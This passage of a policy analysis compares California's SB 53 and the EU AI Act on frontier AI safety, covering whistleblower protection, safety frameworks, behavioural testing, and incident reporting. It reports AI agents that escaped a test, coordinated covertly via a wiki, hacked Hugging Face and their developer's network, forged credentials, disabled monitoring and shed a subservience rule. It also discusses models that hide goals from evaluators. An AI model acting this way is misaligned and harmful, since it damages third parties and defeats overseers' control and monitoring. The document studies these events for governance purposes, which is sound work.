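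In a retaliation case, these employees have to show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

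The act's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of a company's staff, as well as contractors and outside testers. A general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. It would protect an engineer on a product team who reported that OpenAI had skipped a required assessment. But if the same engineer learned that a released model could help people make a biological weapon, and the company's framework promised nothing about such a discovery, there might be no violation to report. The California Report had recommended protecting people who report dangers that break no law, but the act protects only covered employees who do so. Its new protection also does not cover anyone who goes to a journalist.

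Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law does protect safety staff, so "illusion" is unfair in their case, but it is a reasonable warning to everyone else, who might assume from the publicity that the new rules cover them. From January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year, in anonymised form, on what covered employees have disclosed.

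### How much the frameworks promise

A whistleblower or prosecutor also needs a promise specific enough that they can show the company broke it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The paper scores each company on each criterion, gives the passages behind the score and suggests an improvement.

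Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that at least one company had already agreed to do much of what was missing from the others' plans. The gap between the median and this combined score was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

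Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than for holding companies accountable. They also noted that it was legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. OpenAI's dispute with Midas is about this kind of language.

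The scores measure only what the frameworks say, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful company with a thin one. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and other specialists might weight the criteria differently. At least three of the scores are out of date, because Anthropic and xAI have since revised their frameworks and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework did not exist at the time of the study. That framework would probably score higher because it sets out loss-of-control tiers, but it still has no measurable definition of acceptable risk.

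### What behavioural tests can establish

Even if OpenAI had published a Tier 1 rating for loss of control, it would have been unclear how far to rely on it. Companies assess models mainly by giving them tasks and watching what they do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive its developer. A model that hides a trait whenever someone tests for it produces the same results as one that never had the trait.

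OpenAI places models in its higher loss-of-control tiers partly based on their ability to evade tests and monitoring, so a Tier 3 model could produce test results that look like those of a Tier 1 model. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a single round of capability testing as showing the least a model can do, and by sometimes assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

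The argument defeats any claim to certainty, but a test can be useful without giving certainty. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden goal, and *m* the chance that such a model would pass the test. If models without the goal always pass, then:

chance of a hidden goal after a pass = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10%, passing a test that catches four out of five models with the goal (*m* = 0.2) reduces the chance to about 2%. Passing a test that catches one in ten reduces it only to about 9%, and passing one that catches none leaves it at 10%. How much a pass reduces the chance depends on *m*, which companies have no good way to measure for a new model. The value of *m* also tends to rise as models get better at recognising tests.

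Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model *has* some ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it can break into such systems. Astra's "critical" rating is therefore better evidence than a reassuring rating would have been, and transparency reports are generally more trustworthy when they contain bad news.

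The paper is less convincing about SB 53. It compares the access to a model that each law's evidence seems to assume with the access outside testers normally get. It rates California's law "red", meaning that testers cannot close the gap with tools now in wide use. But SB 53 requires companies to summarise their assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. The paper also gives SB 53 and the EU AI Act the same entry for assumed access, yet rates the European law a milder "amber". And it lists civil penalties among the things California dropped after SB 1047, although SB 53 has them.

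Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method, a linear probe, is a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. However, the researchers in that experiment knew which answers were deceptive, whereas a company checking a new model for an unknown goal does not. Outside testers also rarely get the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

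As a more modest step, companies could now train test models to hide a known goal, run their usual tests on them and publish how many they catch. That would give readers a rough estimate of *m*, though a goal that arose by itself might be harder to find.

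## The Hugging Face incident and California's confidential reporting channel

Frameworks and transparency reports mostly describe what a developer expects from its models. For incidents that have already happened, SB 53 relies on a separate, largely secret channel between the developer and the state, set out in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into another company's servers. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in is still disputed.

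### Reports to Cal OES

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. But the act's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under the act.

The report can be very short. According to the text in AGORA, Cal OES must ask for:

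- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The act does not require logs or an explanation of the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

A shorter deadline applies if the developer finds that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES. This rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer lost control of a model that had entered a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators at any moment. Until someone was hurt, the 24-hour rule would apply only if the model had also deceived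 its developer in the way the act describes.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal Cal OES runs for incident reports from both developers and the public. An outside researcher who finds a company's agents misbehaving online can therefore tell the state directly. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

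The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot get one through a records request. Cal OES or the Attorney General may, but need not, send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include the victim of an attack.

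From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only five companies qualified as large frontier developers when the act was signed, so a detailed account of almost any incident would identify the company involved. The reports may therefore contain little more than incident counts.

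Cal OES may eventually let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it finds one that is substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the same portal takes these summaries. They are due every three months unless the developer informs Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable schedule". The act does not require Cal OES to agree to that schedule.

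Cal OES must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public-records exemption also covers them. In some ways the act protects them more tightly than incident reports. The provision on sharing reports with the Legislature and other agencies mentions incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries, and the annual report covers only incidents. The act also does not expressly require Cal OES to review the summaries, and it is unclear what Cal OES could do with one that contained a serious warning.

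The summaries also cover assessments rather than events, so a developer that judged the risk from its internal models to be low could report that conclusion without mentioning that an agent had recently reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff saw an agent do this in late May 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its fullest public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. In May and June the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents running on them were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. One internal team noticed in late May, but the managers who later handled the problem did not know its full extent.

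OpenAI had other warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed what it had found and resumed testing, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

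The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Stuck agents began looking for answers in other companies' systems. On 9 July, one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

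The California Attorney General's Office says that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. According to Axios's report on OpenAI's technical investigation, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for internal systems. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

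Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators linked this to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July. According to the Attorney General's complaint, however, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

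If SB 53 applied, that difference could matter, because the 15-day reporting period starts at discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it and went public two weeks before that deadline. If the team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May had already discovered a reportable incident, the deadline passed before the agents reached Hugging Face. The act does not define discovery or specify when one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

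By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first announced, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI published the full technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks after the first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published an independent investigation the same day.

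### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. **Weight theft or tampering:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophic harm:** harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
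4. **Deception:** a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The provision on weights does not cover this incident. OpenAI's account describes agents taking data and credentials, not the weights of a frontier model. The provision also requires death or injury, and no one was injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would have nothing to report under this provision until someone died or was injured as a result. By then, the developer might be unable to trace the injury to the theft.

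The July attack was the kind of event that the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and involved models that evaded their developer's control. But nothing suggests that it came near $1 billion in damage. Because the act defines the risk by the size of the loss, it is more natural to read the risk as materialising only when a loss of that size occurs, though the wording does not quite rule out that it can materialise in part through smaller harms.

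The legal definition departs furthest from ordinary language on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed", but the incident doesn't qualify as a loss of control under the law because it injured nobody. Property damage doesn't count under this provision. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control or, on the natural reading, as catastrophic harm.

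The remaining provision, on deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they did so by deception, because breaking through a control is not the same as deceiving the people who put it there. However, OpenAI reports that agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems, which is closer to deception.

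The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, even though the attack happened during one. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to find out whether a model could exploit weaknesses in software it had been given as a target, not whether it would escape and attack OpenAI's own network.

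The last condition is that the behaviour demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which would support the argument that this condition was met. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and that getting into 41 servers falls far short of causing mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the condition concerns what the behaviour reveals about future risk, not the harm it caused this time.

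The case that OpenAI had to report the attack is thus reasonable, but not strong enough to make failing to report it a clear violation. California officials have taken different positions. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three months later, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office introducing a new bill, called it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including this one, had met the threshold. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that amended SB 53.

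The state's view is easy to defend on weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control, but Bauer-Kahan's office has the better reading on deception. The act does not expressly authorize Cal OES to settle what the definition means, so in practice each developer is the first to decide whether its own incident qualifies. The reports are also confidential, so outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one as a precaution.

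The Attorney General's lawsuit is somewhat inconsistent with the state's earlier position. Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This wording is close to that of the deception provision. But the suit relies on other laws, so the court may never have to interpret SB 53's definition.

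A later discovery may fit the definition better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If those agents were doing ordinary work for the company, the exception for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have to consider whether the agents had used deception and whether their actions showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

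### How actual harm became the test

The legislature narrowed the definition shortly before passing the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists the changes made since the committee had last voted on SB 53, including one that limited "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". This matches the provisions on model weights and loss of control, which both now require death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, the Hugging Face attack would have been a reportable loss of control, and many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has since admitted to Bonta's office might have been reportable too. The late amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

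A narrow definition was sensible in some ways. The California Report had advised starting with one to keep out trivial reports, and in 2025 nobody knew how often models would escape their developers' control. Some of the 80 cases may well have been minor. But even if each of the five large developers had 80, Cal OES would receive about 400 short reports, which a small team with the right expertise could sort through.

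Injury is also a poor measure of how serious an incident is. If a developer lost control of a frontier model running a warehouse robot, and the robot broke a worker's finger, the developer would have to tell the state. It would not have to report, as a loss of control, hundreds of agents breaking into another company and then attacking their own developer's network. An agency trying to prevent catastrophes would learn much more from the attack than from the accident, because the attack revealed that the developer's containment did not work.

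Several of the people involved now want broader rules. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his original, stricter proposal. Ziosi and colleagues, who defend SB 53 overall, write that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1, would require reporting of losses of control like those of the past summer.

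### The wiki incident and voluntary disclosure

For now, most of what the public knows about these events comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. By December, companies had disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

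State governments also had to ask for information. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena in August, a month before Bonta did.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures about Hugging Face gave the public far more information than a report under SB 53 would have. If the attack had been reportable, Cal OES would have received a short confidential statement, and the public might eventually have seen the incident only as part of an anonymous total. OpenAI instead published a dated account with extracts from the agents' reasoning, a technical report and an outside investigation. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI could hardly have kept its own role quiet for long.

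OpenAI was less forthcoming about an incident that nobody else had noticed yet. In early September, outside researchers and Reuters revealed that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki and were using it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI had not disclosed this, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026). On 5 September, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards and that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

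The wiki incident did much less harm than the Hugging Face attack. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the agents had been doing ordinary web searches, so they cooperated without authorisation even though nobody had asked them to hack anything. He concedes that later events also showed every ability seen in the wiki posts. His main complaint is that OpenAI knew about the posts before the Hugging Face attack and left them out of what METR and Redwood Research could investigate.

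Part of Mowshowitz's evidence is that someone visited the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents' activity there stopped. This suggests that the company had found the posts and intervened, but it does not show who at OpenAI knew or whether they saw the connection to the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. If he is right about the timing, OpenAI had another early warning in addition to those in its own report.

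SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. There was no injury and no sign of catastrophic damage. Only the deception provision might apply, and the messages that agents left during web searches are weak evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. The researchers who found the posts could have reported them to Cal OES, but the office would have been free to ignore them. Mowshowitz concludes that disclosure of rogue AI activity has to be mandatory, because developers should not decide what becomes public.

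OpenAI responded with a more regular voluntary system. When it confirmed the wiki incident, it promised a disclosure framework within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). On 16 September it published reports on six more incidents and announced a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under the new framework. One concerned an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

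The framework is better than waiting for a journalist to ask about an incident. It gives OpenAI's staff a way to raise problems and gives the public accounts of individual incidents, which Cal OES's annual reports will not provide. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, and nobody outside the company can check which incidents it leaves out. Six reports is also few compared with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI later admitted to the Attorney General, although the company has published more reports since September and the two figures may not count the same kinds of event. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

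## The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The European Union gives its regulator a legal right to much of the information that Bonta had to seek by subpoena. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a company that offers one of the most capable models in Europe must test it for large-scale risks and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

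The Act states these duties briefly, and most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Companies may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

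### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, covering harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* as it stood in July 2026, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

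The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test, so it can cover a start-up with no sales. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

Under Article 52, a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. A company that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the run is finished.

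With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model the Commission designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

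The article doesn't specify which arguments would succeed, but one could rest on the definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. At least one of those had passed 10^26 operations by early 2025. A company whose new model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and scores far below the leaders could reasonably argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. However, the Act describes such cases as exceptional. If dozens of companies could make the same argument, it would be better for the Commission to use its power under Article 51 to raise the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommended.

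The Act exempts some models that a provider builds into its own systems for purely internal work, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that fine-tune someone else's model become providers themselves only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*.

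### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models at every level of capability. They must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

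Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from attack.

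The duty to mitigate gives the Act a substantive safety standard of the kind California dropped after SB 1047. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much, which methods are good enough or how many days count as undue delay. The code of practice fills most of these gaps.

### From framework to release decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A company that has signed the Code has to work through them in roughly the following order when it prepares a new model for release.

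The Code first requires a framework. Like a Californian framework, this describes how the company assesses and manages risk, but the Code is more specific about the contents. The company must justify the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

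At least once a year, the company must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. Each new version needs a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. That is stricter than California's rule, although a company could still hide a weakened commitment in a vague changelog.

Next, the company identifies the risks. It has to consider a long list of possibilities, from privacy to the concentration of power, but four risks are compulsory for every model:

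- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** making attacks or accidents easier or more severe.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate".

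The Code requires testers to try to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the misusers in the scenario would have. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which is a useful benchmark when a company is rushing a release.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.

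OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. This seems to conflict with the Code, which allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside those four. OpenAI's "exploratory" tiers for loss of control also fit poorly with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable.

A signatory promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. As in California, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can compare them with other companies' criteria.

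Safeguards against misuse can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, and initially giving access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them.

Security measures must stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing the model. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy their own weights. Companies are not automatically required to plan for foreign intelligence services, but they must plan for any other attackers they expect. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

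### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

Before release, outside experts must also evaluate the model. They must not depend on the company financially or answer to its managers, and the company must give them enough access, time and computing power. The Code lets a company skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full assessment. A company may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and found none, but it must then count their absence as an additional source of uncertainty.

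These evaluators assess the model. Unlike SB 1047, the Code does not require an independent audit of whether the company followed its framework, though it mentions outside auditors as a possible source of assurance where appropriate.

The company reports all of this to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state what would make that justification fail, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples make it harder to hide a poor test behind a good summary. The report also includes any available reports from the outside evaluators and a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

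The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable.

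The Office does not have to approve the report before release. Its officials may first read the justification on release day, or up to three weeks later if the company uses the extension.

### What the public receives

The public gets much less than the AI Office does.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks | The Commission's list of models |
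| Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, normally by release | A summary, if necessary |
| Serious-incident reports | Yes | No requirement |
| Technical documentation | On request | No requirement |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes |

The words "if necessary" significantly limit this duty, because signatories must publish the summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The company makes the first judgement about what it must publish. Signatories also covered by California's SB 53 must publish their frameworks under that law anyway, so Europeans can read documents that EU rules might have let the companies keep private.

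### Serious incidents

A signatory has to report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model did, directly or indirectly:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself | 5 days |
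| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances". The deadline is longer for a death than for a hack, perhaps because a hack may still be spreading, while it can take time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

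Unlike in California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is irreversible. If a model shut down a power grid and engineers restored power the next day, the event would fit better under the five-day deadline for cyberattacks.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It must also describe the evidence of the model's role and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolution, with a root cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. An official who reads all the reports should understand why the incident happened, which a "short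 and plain statement" to Cal OES might not explain.

It is unclear whether every breach in the five-day category legally counts as a serious incident. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines serious incidents as those involving death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and Samwald and colleagues state that the Act's definitions prevail if the Code conflicts with them. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that damaged nothing was not a serious incident. But by signing the Code, it has promised to report such breaches, and it would have to explain why it had not.

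The Act and SB 53 also share some gaps. According to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually. Neither requires companies to report near misses, or has a route for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. The Code partly makes up for the lack of near-miss reporting by requiring a company to update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office if a near miss undermines the model's safety case. But the Code sets no fixed number of days for completing that update, so the Office could learn of a near miss long after it happened.

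### Signatories, refusals and the Digital Omnibus

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means making its own case that its testing, safeguards and security meet the Act's general standards. It must report incidents "without undue delay", but the Code's specific deadlines don't bind it. The Commission could still use the Code as a benchmark for what a careful company does.

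Signing the Code has advantages, but it does not guarantee protection from enforcement. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act lets companies rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is published. This is an official European technical standard that companies can choose to follow. It would provide more certainty than the Code, because the Act presumes that companies meeting a harmonised standard comply with the duties it covers.

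Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent.

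The amended Act leaves the duties described here largely unchanged. It keeps the 10^25 threshold and the four duties in Article 55, and the Commission's official text shows no changes to the notification procedure or the article on fines.

The most relevant change is that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for overseeing an AI system when the same provider makes both the system and the underlying general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). With some exceptions, the same office will therefore oversee a chatbot and the model behind it. That should help when it is unclear whether the model or the surrounding software caused an incident.

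### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to run its own tests and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and intends to use the formal powers when discussions are not enough.

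The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct. Its *Article 101* page lists four grounds: breaking the Act, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a required measure and refusing access to a model. Breaking the Code is not one of them, so if a signatory lacked risk tiers, for example, the Commission would have to show that this was also a failure to assess risk under Article 55. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and the EU's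 Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

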